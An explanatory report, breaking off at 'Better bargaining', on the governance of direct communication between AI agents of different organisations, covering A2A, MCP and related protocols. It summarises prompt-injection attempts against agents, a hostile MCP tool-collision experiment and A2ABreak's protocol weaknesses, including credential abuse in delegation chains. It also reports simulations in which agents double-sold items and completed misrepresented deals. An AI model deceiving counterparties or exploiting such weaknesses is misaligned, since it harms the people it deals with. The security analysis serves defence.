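# Should separately governed AI systems be allowed to communicate directly with each other?

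## What does it mean for separately governed AI systems to communicate directly?

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans a step towards a goal, acts through software tools, observes the result and repeats, with little or no human involvement between steps. Companies use agents to write code, process insurance claims and answer customers, and individuals use them to book flights and cancel subscriptions. Much of this work involves dealing with another person or organisation, who may now have an agent too. The two agents can then exchange questions, offers and commitments before any person reads them. Whether to allow this is a fairly new question for AI governance, and people can easily argue about it while picturing quite different kinds of contact.

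### Agents, principals and separate governance

Bhatia (2026), in *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, uses email to explain the difference between a chatbot and an agent. A chatbot drafts the message, while an agent can look up the relevant information, write the message and send it.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study written at Australia's Gradient Institute for the Australian government, describes how an AI agent works. A large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text, does the planning. Software around the model, called the harness, turns its output into actions such as a web search or a payment, then turns the outcome back into text for the model. This loop lets an agent try something, register that it failed and try something else. A firm can build approval points into the harness, where a person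 must agree before the agent goes on. When Reid and colleagues write that an agent "plans" or "negotiates", they mean that it produces what a planning or negotiating person would produce, and they make no claim about understanding or intent.

Two AI systems are separately governed if no single organisation can set the rules for both, inspect both or switch both off. Agents with different principals (the people, firms or states they act for) are not necessarily separately governed. *Agent to Agent communication is coming. How will it work?* (Hylak, 2026) reproduces posts by users of Instinct, a personal agent that people reach by text message, phone or email. One user had it ask a sister's Instinct for her Netflix code, and another had it contact a boyfriend's Instinct to plan a surprise. These agents acted for different people, but one company runs them all and could presumably inspect both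 sides or stop the exchange. If the sister had used a rival company's agent, the two agents would have been separately governed.

Some cases are hard to classify. For example, two firms can rent the same model from one supplier, which could withdraw it from both. Reid and colleagues treat a firm and its supplier as jointly deploying one agent, which suggests counting the two firms as separate parties that share a component. That seems right for most purposes, since the supplier does not write either firm's instructions, but the firms are less separate than they look from outside.

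### Three tiers of shared authority

Reid and colleagues classify contact between agents by the least governance that any two of them share. Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent and can enforce any rule it chooses across the whole system. Under federated governance, several organisations run their own agents but accept shared rules, which they negotiate among themselves or take from a mediating party such as a marketplace. Open environments have no common authority, and any order comes from standards that participants adopt voluntarily.

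Take a retailer whose purchasing agent needs ten thousand cardboard boxes, and suppose that an agent answers on the selling side.

If the seller is the retailer's own packaging division, the exchange falls under singular governance. One company wrote the instructions for both agents, holds the logs of both and can stop both. The order may still go wrong, because one agent can misread the other, but the company can trace the mistake and fix either end. (Reid and colleagues would let a division or even a team count as an organisation if it has its own authority. On the definition used here, the two agents are not separately governed as long as head office can overrule both.)

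If the seller is an outside firm with a standing supply agreement, each company controls only its own agent, and the two want different prices. Their exchange relies on the agreement, which might define "delivery" and "authorise payment", require both firms to test their agents together and set out how they settle disputes. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because an international framework covers both. The buyer's half of such a supply arrangement already exists at Walmart, where agents from the software company Pactum negotiate with suppliers within set limits, but people still respond on the suppliers' behalf.

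In an open environment, the purchasing agent finds a box maker through a public listing, and there is no contract. The retailer may not know who runs the selling agent, or whether five well-reviewed sellers are one party using five names. Reid and colleagues hold that the safe starting point is distrust. They see two ways to proceed. The retailer can restrict its agent's tools so tightly that no bad counterparty could do much harm, or it can let the agent range widely but deal only with agents that can show they follow the same voluntary standards. The second option requires registries of identity and reputation, which are still largely immature.

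The messages about boxes could be identical in all three versions, and the technology doesn't determine the tier either. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that A2A, an open standard for finding another organisation's agent and giving it a task, standardises the exchange but not the legal relationship between the organisations. Two firms can therefore have a working link without any agreement between them. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources commissioned the Gradient Institute's work, and its own summary, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), says that which controls are available, and who can use them, depends on how much governance the parties share, not on how the agents are built. An exchange can also change tiers partway through. If the purchasing agent follows a link from the selling agent that leads out of the marketplace, the marketplace's rules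 no longer cover what happens next.

### What counts as direct

Conversations between people about AI don't count as direct communication between AI systems. For example, if Washington and Beijing set up a line for reporting AI incidents, their officials would exchange messages, but the two countries' AI systems would not.

Ordinary software has also passed records between organisations for decades without anyone calling it conversation. In online advertising, programs acting for advertisers and publishers bid against each other in auctions that an exchange completes in milliseconds. Each bid is a fixed-format message, which contains only set fields with set permitted values, and the receiving program can reject anything else. Reid and colleagues note that agents built on language models have not yet entered these auctions.

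Agents can exchange free text as well as fixed-format messages, over either a mediated or a direct channel. In a mediated channel, a person, a third party or a gateway (software at an organisation's boundary that checks and records messages) sits between the systems and can hold, change or refuse messages. In a direct channel, nobody can do this while a message is in transit. *Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026), which tests the risks of several agent protocols, gives an example of each: A2A connects one agent to another point to point, while the BCS protocol coordinates its participants through a central service.

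Whether communication is direct depends not only on how the systems are connected but also on whether anything between them can stop a message. If a firm routes its A2A traffic through a gateway that blocks suspicious messages, the channel is mediated. Agents connected through a central service that forwards every message are still, in effect, in direct contact. Logging messages for later review does not make a channel mediated either.

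Isolation, the opposite of an open channel, means that nothing one AI system produces reaches the other except through people or approved, limited interfaces. It requires more than a ban on messages, because agents that never address each other may still affect each other through a shared calendar, a codebase or a public web page. Reid and colleagues count any route by which one agent affects another as a link, including a file that both can read and write.

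### Why agents are not ordinary linked software

A programmer connecting two conventional systems reads the other side's documentation and writes code that uses it, but with agents, the model does the reading. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) traces the sequence in A2A. An agent with a task to delegate fetches a description that the other organisation has published about its own agent, and puts the free text of that description into its model's context (the text the model is working from). It then decides whether to call on the other agent, so the other organisation's wording can influence that decision before any task has begun.

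The same context also holds the principal's instructions, and a model may fail to keep the two apart. In prompt injection, someone exploits this by placing text where an AI system will read it, to get the system to treat it as an instruction. Reid and colleagues cite a risk assessment of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, which found 506 such attempts in 72 hours. The count doesn't establish how often an agent obeyed, but it suggests that where agents read each other's writing, people will try to use that writing to steer them.

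Even honest text can lead to errors, because agents fill gaps with assumptions. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical contractor who asks a company chatbot for a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request as a plain sentence to a booking agent, which assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had sent a form, the empty field for the departure airport would have made the booking agent stop and ask. Both agents belong to one employer, but the same mistake could happen between agents from two firms. The firms would find it harder to trace, and a form would help them less, since the sender and receiver may interpret a field such as "deadline" differently.

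Hylak gives an example of how direct communication disrupts the usual way of limiting access. In conventional software, a developer writes the limit into the code, so a request for emails can return only the user's own, whatever anyone types. But suppose a roommate's agent asks Hylak's agent whether he has bought dish soap lately, which seems fine, and then asks for the most embarrassing thing he has ever bought. Both questions require the tool that lists his orders, so controlling access to that tool can't allow one question and block the other. Something has to judge the question, and Hylak expects that job to move from the surrounding code to the model. Others would rather narrow the questions an outside agent can ask.

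An agent also chooses its next step while it is running, so it may use a tool that nobody considered when the firm approved the system, perhaps through MCP, an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Testing an agent therefore shows only a range of likely behaviour, which is weaker evidence than the same test would give about a conventional program.

### How common such contact is

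By most accounts, deliberate links between organisations' agents are still rare. Reid and colleagues consulted practitioners from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups, and found two main patterns in mid-2026. Firms either used agents internally, where staff or automatic tests could check the output, or gave customers tightly limited agents that answered queries and extracted information from documents. They had not yet seen an organisation deliberately connect agents across several business functions, let alone across companies. They thank ten people for these consultations, so this is an informed impression from a small sample. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) reports similar caution in a survey, where every wholesale firm, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms limited their agents to looking things up.

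Separately governed agents can also come into contact without anyone planning it. Reid and colleagues warn that a firm may build a service for human customers and believe it governs the whole system, when some customers have begun to send agents. The firm's own agent is then dealing with an outside agent that the firm has never tested it against. Payment companies have started to make agents identifiable. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks recognise that an agent made the purchase. But no firm can force disclosure. An agent can use the page meant for people, and the puzzles websites use to keep machines out are becoming less effective against capable agents.

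Consumer use is growing fast enough to make this a practical concern. According to Huxiu's *个人Agent公司Instinct完成10亿美元C轮融资，估值100亿美元* (2026), Instinct's user numbers were growing by 10 to 11% a day in September 2026, and its users were making purchases through it at a rate of more than $1 billion a year, about half of them for travel.

Figures for web traffic look more dramatic but need more careful interpretation. In *Measuring the AI-Driven Internet*, Edwards (2026) reports that traffic from agents that act on websites grew by 7,851% in 2025, or roughly eightyfold, and that 2.3% of agents' activity took place on checkout pages. Edwards was writing for HUMAN Security, a cybersecurity firm that sells tools for managing such traffic. The growth also started from a very small base. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*, a summary of the same data, puts agents at a tiny percentage of the total even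 after this growth, and Fortune (2026) reports that crawlers gathering training data account for 67.5% of AI-driven traffic. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, writing for the network company Cloudflare in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, report that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human, but that figure covers bots of every kind.

None of these numbers measures how many messages pass between agents with different owners. Counting the agents would not help much either. Moltbook listed over 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could confirm only about 17,000 people behind them.

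### The main answers

One answer is that any agent should be able to contact any other by default, as with email, with each principal looking after its own side. Some agents already work this way. Reid and colleagues describe OpenClaw, an open-source agent that checks its users in for flights and deals with customer-service systems without a register of acceptable counterparties. Hylak worries a good deal about privacy but offers an argument for open contact. People who can't have several limited agents that talk to one another may hand everything to a single agent, which Hylak thinks is probably more dangerous. An agent that knows about someone's therapy should perhaps be unable to email a colleague.

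A larger body of writing favours allowing contact under certain conditions. In *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions*, Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz (2025) use shipping as a model. Ships from competing nations can share the sea because they broadcast who they are and where they are heading, and because maritime law sets out their obligations. For agents, they propose unique identifiers, registries and central reporting of incidents. They concede that shipping is the simpler case. One important difference is that a single agent can present itself as a thousand agents, which would be hard for a ship to do.

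The most restrictive of the main answers is to close direct channels in high-stakes settings and tolerate them elsewhere. The best support for it comes from Reid and colleagues, who point out that once an agent has bound its principal to another organisation, or handed over data, the principal can't undo it alone. Any remedy has to come through negotiation or the courts, at human speed. That is a nuisance for a box order, but where the loss would be grave or permanent, people who hold this view would keep the systems isolated and accept the delay of having a person carry the message.

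## How do agents from different organisations talk to each other today?

If the retailer and the box maker wanted to connect their agents today, they would probably start with A2A, an interoperability standard. Such standards are published message formats and procedures that agents from any maker can follow. The firms could write custom software instead, but each would have to do that again for every new partner. In an example from IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?*, an inventory agent detects that a product is running low and notifies the firm's order agent, which contacts outside suppliers' agents over A2A.

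### One order, step by step

Suppose the retailer already has an account with the box maker. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* sets out what each company's agent has to do. In its terms, the retailer's agent is the client, because it starts the exchange, and the box maker's agent is the remote agent.

The client first fetches the remote agent's Agent Card, the file in which an A2A agent states who it is, what it can do and how to reach it. In *A2A v1.0*, a two-part guide for developers, Ghumare (2026) explains that the card normally sits at the same path on every website, so a client that knows the box maker's domain name can find it. The card must include a name, a description, the addresses where the agent accepts messages and a list of skills, which for the box maker might include "quote for packaging" and "take packaging orders". The name of the organisation behind the agent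 is optional.

Next, the client authenticates itself using one of the methods listed on the card, such as a secret key or a temporary token from a login service. The retailer might have received its key when it opened its account with the box maker. Anyone can usually read the card, but the remote agent must reject any request with missing or invalid credentials.

The client can now send its first message. In simplified form, it might look like this:

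```
{
  "messageId": "msg-1",
  "parts": [
    { "text": "Please deliver these to our main warehouse by 15 January." },
    { "data": { "item": "carton 40x30x20 cm", "quantity": 10000 } }
  ]
}
```

The first part is free text, which the box maker's model has to interpret, and the second is structured data, which ordinary software can check. A2A allows both, along with files and links, but it doesn't define fields such as "quantity", so the two firms have to agree on those themselves.

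For a simple question, the remote agent can reply with one message and leave it there. For an order, it would normally open a task, which is a record with its own identifier and a status. The status starts at "submitted" and moves to "working". Four statuses end a task: completed, failed, cancelled and rejected. Two others pause it, one because the remote agent needs more information and the other because it needs authorisation. (A ninth value exists only as a technical placeholder.)

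Suppose the warehouse has two loading bays and the order doesn't specify which one to use. The box maker's agent changes the task's status to "input required" and attaches a question. The retailer's agent replies with a message that includes the task's identifier, and the work resumes. This lets an agent ask instead of guessing, which is how the conference traveller ended up with the wrong flight, but the agent still has to recognise that something is missing. The procedure is the same whether the answer comes from a person at the retailer or from its agent.

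Boxes take days to make, so the retailer's agent can check the task periodically, keep a connection open for live updates, or give the box maker's agent an address to send them to. The task's output, which A2A calls an artifact, might be an order confirmation with a price and a delivery date. Once the task is complete, neither side can add to it, so changing the order requires a new task. The firms also have to agree on whether "completed" means that the box maker has accepted the order or that the boxes have arrived.

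Some details of A2A matter more for an order than for a research question. If the connection drops and the retailer's agent sends the order again, A2A allows the box maker's agent to recognise the duplicate but doesn't require it to. The retailer's agent can ask to cancel, but the cancellation may fail.

### What the agents hide from each other

The retailer's agent sees only the card, the messages, the task's status and the result. It has no access to the other agent's model, memory, tools or plans. A2A's designers call this opaque execution, and it is a large part of the standard's commercial appeal. The box maker, for example, would not want a customer's agent to read the lowest price it will accept.

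*A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), the first systematic security analysis of A2A, points out that a client cannot check what the remote agent does with the data and credentials it receives, or how it produced its answer. The retailer can't tell through A2A whether a quoted price came from the box maker's price list or from a model's guess.

The remote agent may also store more information than the client can see. A2A lets agents group related messages and tasks under a shared context identifier, which an agent may use to keep a history of the conversation. If the retailer's agent mentions an upcoming sale while ordering boxes, the retailer can't see whether that remark affects the remote agent's next quote.

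### MCP and the other protocols

The box maker's agent probably needs a stock database and a price list to answer the retailer. It might reach them through MCP, which Anthropic introduced in November 2024 to reduce the need for custom connectors. Without a common standard, connecting ten applications to twenty services may take 200 connectors, one for each pair. With a standard, it takes only 30, one for each application and service. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted MCP in early 2025.

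The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* recommends MCP for tools and A2A for agents. A tool, such as a calculator, usually performs one specific function with well-defined inputs and outputs. An agent may need to ask questions, work for several days or decline the job. But a firm can also put an agent behind an MCP connection and present it as a tool. Lotfi and colleagues describe MCP servers as subordinate to the application that calls them, but this is accurate only if the same organisation controls both.

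Three other protocols take different approaches. One, IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), merged into A2A in August 2025. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) still treats ACP as a separate protocol and describes it as having distinct message types for making, accepting, rejecting and countering a proposal. In A2A, by contrast, the box maker's counteroffer would be ordinary message content.

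The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) focuses more on identity. Each agent has a decentralised identifier, a unique name tied to a cryptographic key, so it can prove who it is without a central registry. ANP also lets agents choose the communication format for each exchange.

*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) explains how Agora takes that flexibility further. Agora's designers start from the premise that it is hard for one protocol to handle many kinds of message, run efficiently and be easy to adopt at the same time. Agents using Agora can negotiate a format in natural language, record it in a shared document and reuse it later. This could save a lot of programming, but two firms' agents might settle on a format that nobody at either firm has reviewed.

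### From a Google project to a shared standard

Google launched A2A in April 2025 with support from more than 50 companies. In June, it transferred the project to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software. The project's founding members there included Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and SAP. The project froze version 1.0, its first stable specification, on 12 March 2026. In August, A2A joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation also hosts.

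Version 1.0 of A2A changed the message format enough that software written for version 0.3 needs a compatibility mode to read it. According to Ghumare, an agent that doesn't state its version counts as a 0.3 agent. The official JavaScript toolkit didn't fully support 1.0 until July 2026, so two firms that both "support A2A" may still need to do some work before their agents can connect.

The adoption figures come mostly from A2A's promoters. In April 2026, the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* reported that more than 150 organisations supported A2A, as did the main Google, Microsoft and AWS platforms. It also reported 22,000 GitHub stars, but a star is just a bookmark that any user can add. An organisation can support a standard without using it, or use it only to connect its own agents.

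As of late July 2026, Lumar's *A2A agent card*, a software vendor's reference page, described A2A as standard inside enterprise agent platforms but still rare on the open web, where Lumar could not verify any identifiable publisher of a public Agent Card. Nobody had independently measured adoption.

Some companies have connected their agents to those of other companies. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) reports that Huawei has made A2A the standard link between Celia, the assistant in its operating system, and the agents inside apps. Tencent is among the first to integrate a major app, WeChat, so that users can ask an assistant to send a message or start a call. Because a different company controls each agent, this is a better example of separate governance than most. The use is fairly narrow, though, since both agents serve the phone's user. This is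 reasonably consistent with Reid and colleagues' impression that firms had not yet connected their business agents across companies.

### What an Agent Card proves

The box maker writes its own Agent Card, including the descriptions of its agent's skills, and A2A has no check on whether the contents are true. A firm that has never made a box could therefore publish a card offering to supply ten thousand by Friday.

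Owners have been able to sign their cards since version 0.3, released in July 2025. The owner calculates a signature from the card's exact contents with a private key, and a client with the matching public key can detect any later change. Version 1.0 standardised how signatures are produced and checked, but signing is still optional. In the second part of the guide, Ghumare urges developers to make checking signatures their first security task, because a client that skips this may send its work to an address that a stranger chose.

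The Linux Foundation describes signed cards as "cryptographic identity verification", which slightly overstates what they offer, because a signature shows only that whoever holds a certain key approved the card. To know that the key belongs to the box maker, the retailer needs another source it trusts, such as a list of keys exchanged along with the contract. Even then, the box maker can sign a card that exaggerates how fast it can deliver. Lotfi and colleagues propose letting an independent party vouch for particular skills, though they concede that this would not guarantee how the agent behaves in practice.

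Other protocols have similar problems to different degrees. Anbiaee and colleagues at the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity and Mastercard rated MCP, A2A, Agora and ANP on twelve weaknesses in setup, operation and updates. They scored the likelihood and impact of each weakness from 1 to 3 and multiplied the two scores. A product of 1 or 2 meant low risk, 3 or 4 medium, and 6 or 9 high.

ANP had the lowest risk at setup because its identifiers are unique and cryptographic. MCP and Agora had the highest, and A2A fell in between because it authenticates connections but has no global registry to stop two agents from using the same name. A2A's risk was also moderate during operation, while MCP and Agora rated high overall. Updates posed medium to high risks for all four protocols, partly because old permissions can outlast the software version they were meant for.

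These ratings are expert judgements based on how the protocols work. Anbiaee and colleagues had no record of incidents because there were so few public deployments. They also describe A2A's cards as unsigned, which was already out of date, so their assessment may be too harsh on that point.

Researchers tested one weakness in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) experimentally. They built a small payment assistant and connected it to two servers, one legitimate and one hostile, that offered a tool with the same name. They ran the payment task 100 times under each of several rules for choosing between the two tools. When the assistant took the first tool listed, it used the hostile server either every time or never, depending on which server's tool came first. When the tools had identical descriptions and the assistant chose at random, it picked the hostile server in 52 of the 100 runs.

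The selection rules almost guarantee those numbers, so the numbers are weak evidence of how often commercial products would make the same mistake. The experiment does show that MCP had no built-in safeguard against it, because MCP doesn't tie a tool's name to its provider.

### What A2ABreak found

Lotfi and colleagues examined A2A in much more detail. With the help of language models, they broke the specification into 929 short statements and checked each against the original text. They used the 283 statements that described changes in an exchange to build a finite-state machine, a map of every state the exchange can be in and every permitted move between states. After they removed duplicates, the map had 37 states and 76 moves.

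A model then searched the map for ways a participant could defeat one of A2A's security goals without breaking any of the protocol's rules. A further step checked whether each candidate could be refuted, and three of the researchers reviewed the remaining ones by hand. Throughout, the researchers assumed that every participant followed all mandatory and recommended rules and turned on every optional safeguard, including signed cards, so the results are hard to blame on careless installation.

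Five searches produced 17 candidates. The automated check threw out one, and the reviewers removed a duplicate and four more that existing rules already prevented. That left eleven weaknesses:

| Stage of the exchange | Number | What A2A lacks |
|---|---:|---|
| Finding an agent | 2 | Proof of claimed skills; a sound basis for trusting signing keys |
| Starting a task | 1 | Ownership of a shared conversation context |
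| Carrying out the task | 4 | Safeguards for live updates after access ends, results sent in pieces, simultaneous access and notification addresses |
| Pausing for input or permission | 4 | Limits on added permissions, identity across several agents, protection against circular delegation, and a time limit on pauses |

For comparison, the team gave a model the specification without the map. The model suggested nine attacks in two attempts, and none passed the same checks. So the map seems to have made a difference, although the comparison used only one model.

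The reviewers confirmed 11 of the 15 distinct candidates that reached them, a precision of 73.3%. The paper also gives a combined accuracy score of 84.6%, but that figure is correct only if the method missed nothing. The reviewers looked only at candidates the method had produced, so there may well be other weaknesses. Lotfi and colleagues didn't test live A2A systems, but they built separate machine-checked models of three findings. In each case, the problem appeared with A2A's existing protections and disappeared when they added their proposed fix. They have reported the two findings they consider most severe to A2A's maintainers, who are working with them on changes.

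### When one agent passes work to another

One of those two findings concerns delegation. Suppose the retailer in the box order wants its logo on the boxes, and the box maker's agent passes the printing to a print firm's agent. The print firm's agent needs access to artwork in the retailer's account with a design service, so it pauses with the status "authorisation required". The box maker's agent does the same, and the request goes back to the retailer.

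Ghumare considers this useful for long jobs, since requests for permission can follow the same route as the work. Under A2A's rules for limiting the danger, the pause doesn't itself grant permission, and credentials should travel by a separate route that the requesting agent controls, so that the agents in between can't read them.

Lotfi and colleagues explain that A2A establishes identity only between agents in direct contact. The print firm's agent knows that the box maker's agent is calling but has no standard way to confirm that the retailer is behind the job. The retailer receives a request from the box maker's agent, with no standard field to show which agent needs the access or how many firms lie in between. The retailer therefore can't make sure that a credential reaches only the right agent, and a dishonest firm in the middle could take advantage of this.

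One proposed remedy is to send each request with a signed record of who started the job and who has handled it since. The same proposal would restrict each credential so that only its intended recipient could use it.

### The missing governance fields

Kang and Diponegoro examined whether existing protocols could support a group of agents making a decision together. Drawing on organisational theory, earlier research on multi-agent systems and corporate governance standards, they listed six requirements: membership, deliberation, voting, a record of dissent, escalation to a human, and an audit trail. They gave each protocol two points for every requirement it fully supported, one for every requirement it partly supported and none otherwise, for a maximum of 12.

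A2A scored 1 because its Agent Cards are something like a membership list. MCP also scored 1, and ANP scored 0. ACP scored 2, as did ERC-8004, a draft Ethereum standard for recording agents' identities and reputations. None of the five had provisions for voting, recording dissent or escalating a decision to a human.

These scores are less of a problem for ordinary trade than they look, because the retailer and the box maker don't need to vote on the price of cardboard. Voting and dissent would matter more if agents from several firms had to decide together whether a product met a safety standard. But escalation and audit trails matter even when there are only two parties.

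A2A lets an agent pause for input, and its designers had human involvement in mind. Kang and Diponegoro still mark escalation as absent because A2A doesn't define when a decision must go to a person. The message format also has no standard field to show whether a person approved the contents, so the retailer could receive an acceptance of its order without knowing whether anyone at the box maker had seen it. For payments, a separate standard, the Agent Payments Protocol, adds an authorisation step alongside A2A.

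The rules for record-keeping are also loose. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets the remote agent decide which messages to keep in a task's history, and the client must not rely on finding a message there unless the firms have separately agreed to keep it. If the retailer and the box maker later disagreed about the promised delivery date, the retailer might have only its own log, which the box maker could dispute. Firms could add approval fields or tamper-evident records through A2A's extension mechanism, but Kang and Diponegoro found that nobody had yet proposed a governance extension.

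### Should the standard settle these questions?

Supporters of A2A can reasonably reply that a communication standard should carry messages and leave policy to its users. Ghumare takes this position when discussing trust, arguing that a client should check the signature on a card and then decide separately whether to work with the organisation behind it. This division is practical because hospitals and florists need different approval rules, and A2A's supporters include direct competitors that might never have agreed on a common set. Similarly, a web browser can make a secure connection to a shop without judging whether the shop is honest.

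This reply is convincing where one firm can solve the problem alone. The retailer can refuse unsigned cards, limit its agent to approved suppliers and require a person to confirm large orders. The box maker can check who owns a conversation before its agent uses the history, and it can set its own time limit on paused tasks. Lotfi and colleagues count both of the box maker's problems among their eleven weaknesses because they don't accept that vaguely leaving a matter to implementers is a deliberate design choice. Someone who thinks implementers should handle these matters would count fewer weaknesses.

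The reply is weaker where a firm depends on another firm's safeguard. The retailer may benefit from the box maker's check on conversation histories, but it can't see whether the check exists. The reply doesn't work at all for delegation chains, because a signed record of who started a job is useful only if every agent passes it on in a form the next one can read. The agents therefore need a common rule. Lotfi and colleagues argue on these grounds for putting the record into the protocol itself or a standard extension, and their argument seems right.

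A2A's maintainers have always set some policy themselves. The standard already requires agents to reject requests without credentials and to show each client only the tasks it has permission to see. The Linux Foundation also plans to work on registries and security practices. The maintainers could therefore standardise the safeguards that need everyone's cooperation and let each firm choose its own suppliers and spending limits.

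Until they do, firms with a supply agreement can cover much of the gap by adding signing keys, limits on subcontracting and a list of the records each firm must keep. Firms that meet through a public listing have no agreement to amend.

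## What is gained by letting them talk directly?

The retailer and the box maker could avoid many of A2A's weaknesses by having two employees email each other, but supporters of direct contact between agents think this would waste a lot of time and money. They expect agents to connect firms more cheaply, speed up orders, find better deals, detect threats sooner and reduce the power of large platforms. Several of these benefits are supported by reasonable evidence, but most of it comes from cases with an AI agent on only one side, or from experiments on a single shared platform. This makes it easy to credit direct channels with gains that firms could get in other ways.

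### Cheaper integration

Suppose twenty firms all want to trade with each other, and each pair builds its own link. Every firm needs 19 links, and each link serves two firms, so the total is 20 × 19 ÷ 2, or 190. With a common standard, they need only 20 implementations, one per firm. A twenty-first firm would need 20 new links without the standard and one implementation with it.

Real markets need fewer links than this, because direct rivals rarely buy from each other, but the saving is still large, as it was for MCP's applications and services. More seriously, the calculation covers only technical work. The twenty firms may still have to negotiate up to 190 sets of prices, delivery terms and liability rules.

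The saving doesn't depend on a direct channel either. All twenty firms could connect to one marketplace, which would take 20 links. They could also agree on fixed message formats, as firms have done for decades with electronic data interchange (EDI) for documents such as orders and invoices. But EDI hasn't removed the problem. *When AI Agents Drive Logistics Operations* (Roy and Das, 2026) explains that a large freight customer still has to translate its data into each carrier's own format, while a small one types the shipment into each carrier's website.

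Language models can often work out that one carrier's "gross weight" is another's "total mass", which could make it easier to connect their systems. In *Your agents are leaving the building*, Grannis (2026) quotes a Google Cloud colleague, Ashwin Ram, who expects agents to work with partners' agents without custom integration for each new relationship. The firms would still have to agree on what terms such as "deadline" mean, and another colleague, John Abel, warns in the same piece that "things break fast" when they don't.

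### Faster exchange

Firms already work much faster with an agent on just one side of an exchange. ITLN's *C.H. Robinson deploys AI agents to accelerate global freight routing* (2026) reports that the logistics company's agents prepare a price quote in two to three minutes, down from up to three days for ocean shipments and up to a day for air cargo. The agents have produced more than 80,000 quotes for over 3,600 customers. But a quote may still sit in a customer's inbox until the next morning, and an agent on the customer's side could remove that wait.

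Pactum's negotiations for Walmart also have people on the other side. FOX Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* reports that Pactum's chatbot closed deals in days instead of weeks. It negotiated with 2,000 suppliers at once and saved Walmart an average of 3%. About 75% of suppliers preferred it to a human negotiator, and Pactum reports 82% for a Walmart campaign on payment terms. Suppliers may be reluctant to complain about such a large customer, but many would plausibly rather answer a chatbot when it suits them than wait for a busy buyer.

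Companies differ in how much they let these systems decide. According to MIT CTL's *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, Walmart's system agrees on replenishment terms for cheap, frequently bought goods without human approval. At Maersk, the shipping company, a human expert approves the final agreement. This adds some time at the end but keeps most of what the system saves during the bargaining.

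Companies can also automate both ends without having two agents converse. Newsroom America's *Flexport Opens Its Freight Platform to AI Agents With MCP* (2026) reports that clients' agents can now search rates, track shipments and book freight through Flexport's MCP connection. An agent books at a rate the client has already negotiated and gets back a booking number and a transit time. Flexport's side can be ordinary software. For routine orders, this probably delivers most of the speed of a conversation, and it gives the outside agent far fewer ways to cause trouble.

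### Better matches

Conversation is more useful when a seller hasn't published everything the buyer needs to know. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated market built at Microsoft. Assistant agents acted for customers, and service agents acted for restaurants or building contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

Each customer wanted certain items and amenities, and a purchase that lacked even one of them was worth nothing. The researchers set the value of a complete purchase at twice the average price of the items. Suppose a customer wants a plate of flautas at a restaurant with live music, and the average price is $11. A $12 plate at a restaurant with music leaves the customer $10 better off, because the meal is worth $22. A $9 plate at a restaurant without music leaves the customer $9 worse off. An assistant can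 avoid that mistake by asking about the music.

Agents running on the commercial models beat two simpler methods: choosing at random among the businesses with the right menu, and choosing the cheapest of those without knowing their amenities. When the researchers gave each assistant the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result.

That best possible result was the cheapest business that met all the customer's requirements, chosen from a complete list of menus, amenities and prices. Ordinary software can find that business almost instantly if businesses publish those details in fixed fields. Agents therefore add the most where a full list is impractical, such as when a box maker will cut cardboard to almost any size.

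The assistants also made some poor choices. They accepted the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. Bansal and colleagues put the typical advantage of replying first at 10 to 30 times, although their most balanced result was closer to 4.5 times. In a market like this, a box maker would gain more by speeding up its server than by improving its boxes.

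Increasing the number of search results from three to 100 in the restaurant market reduced the total benefit to customers by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on a minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. These models are now more than a year old, so the exact figures probably don't apply to current ones.

More recent models have shown a different weakness. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a second-hand marketplace with 100 agents that bought and sold for users. After 30 simulated days, the researchers copied the market, put a chosen model in charge of 20 of the agents and ran the copy for another week. They did this with five models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in three starting markets and under three sets of instructions, for 45 runs in total.

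All five models tried to promise the same item to several buyers, even under ordinary instructions. Deadlines and sales targets raised agreed deals from 1,457 to 1,921, and every model made more of these conflicting promises. Under ordinary instructions, 15.4% of the tested sellers' agreed deals went through even though the item was missing or in worse condition than advertised. When the researchers told the agents to exploit other traders, the figure rose to 33.4%.

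The simulated platform didn't reserve an item when a seller accepted an offer, so the agents had to keep track of their own promises. A platform that reserved items could block most double-selling without making any agent more capable. It could also reduce the advantage of replying first by holding every offer until a deadline and showing them together. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) argues more generally that current agent protocols let an agent reach a resource, pay for it and check another agent's identity, but don't determine who gets the resource when several agents compete for it. Auctions and other market mechanisms have long done this for people. On this evidence, agents match buyers and sellers better through a third party than in direct contact.

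### Better bargaining

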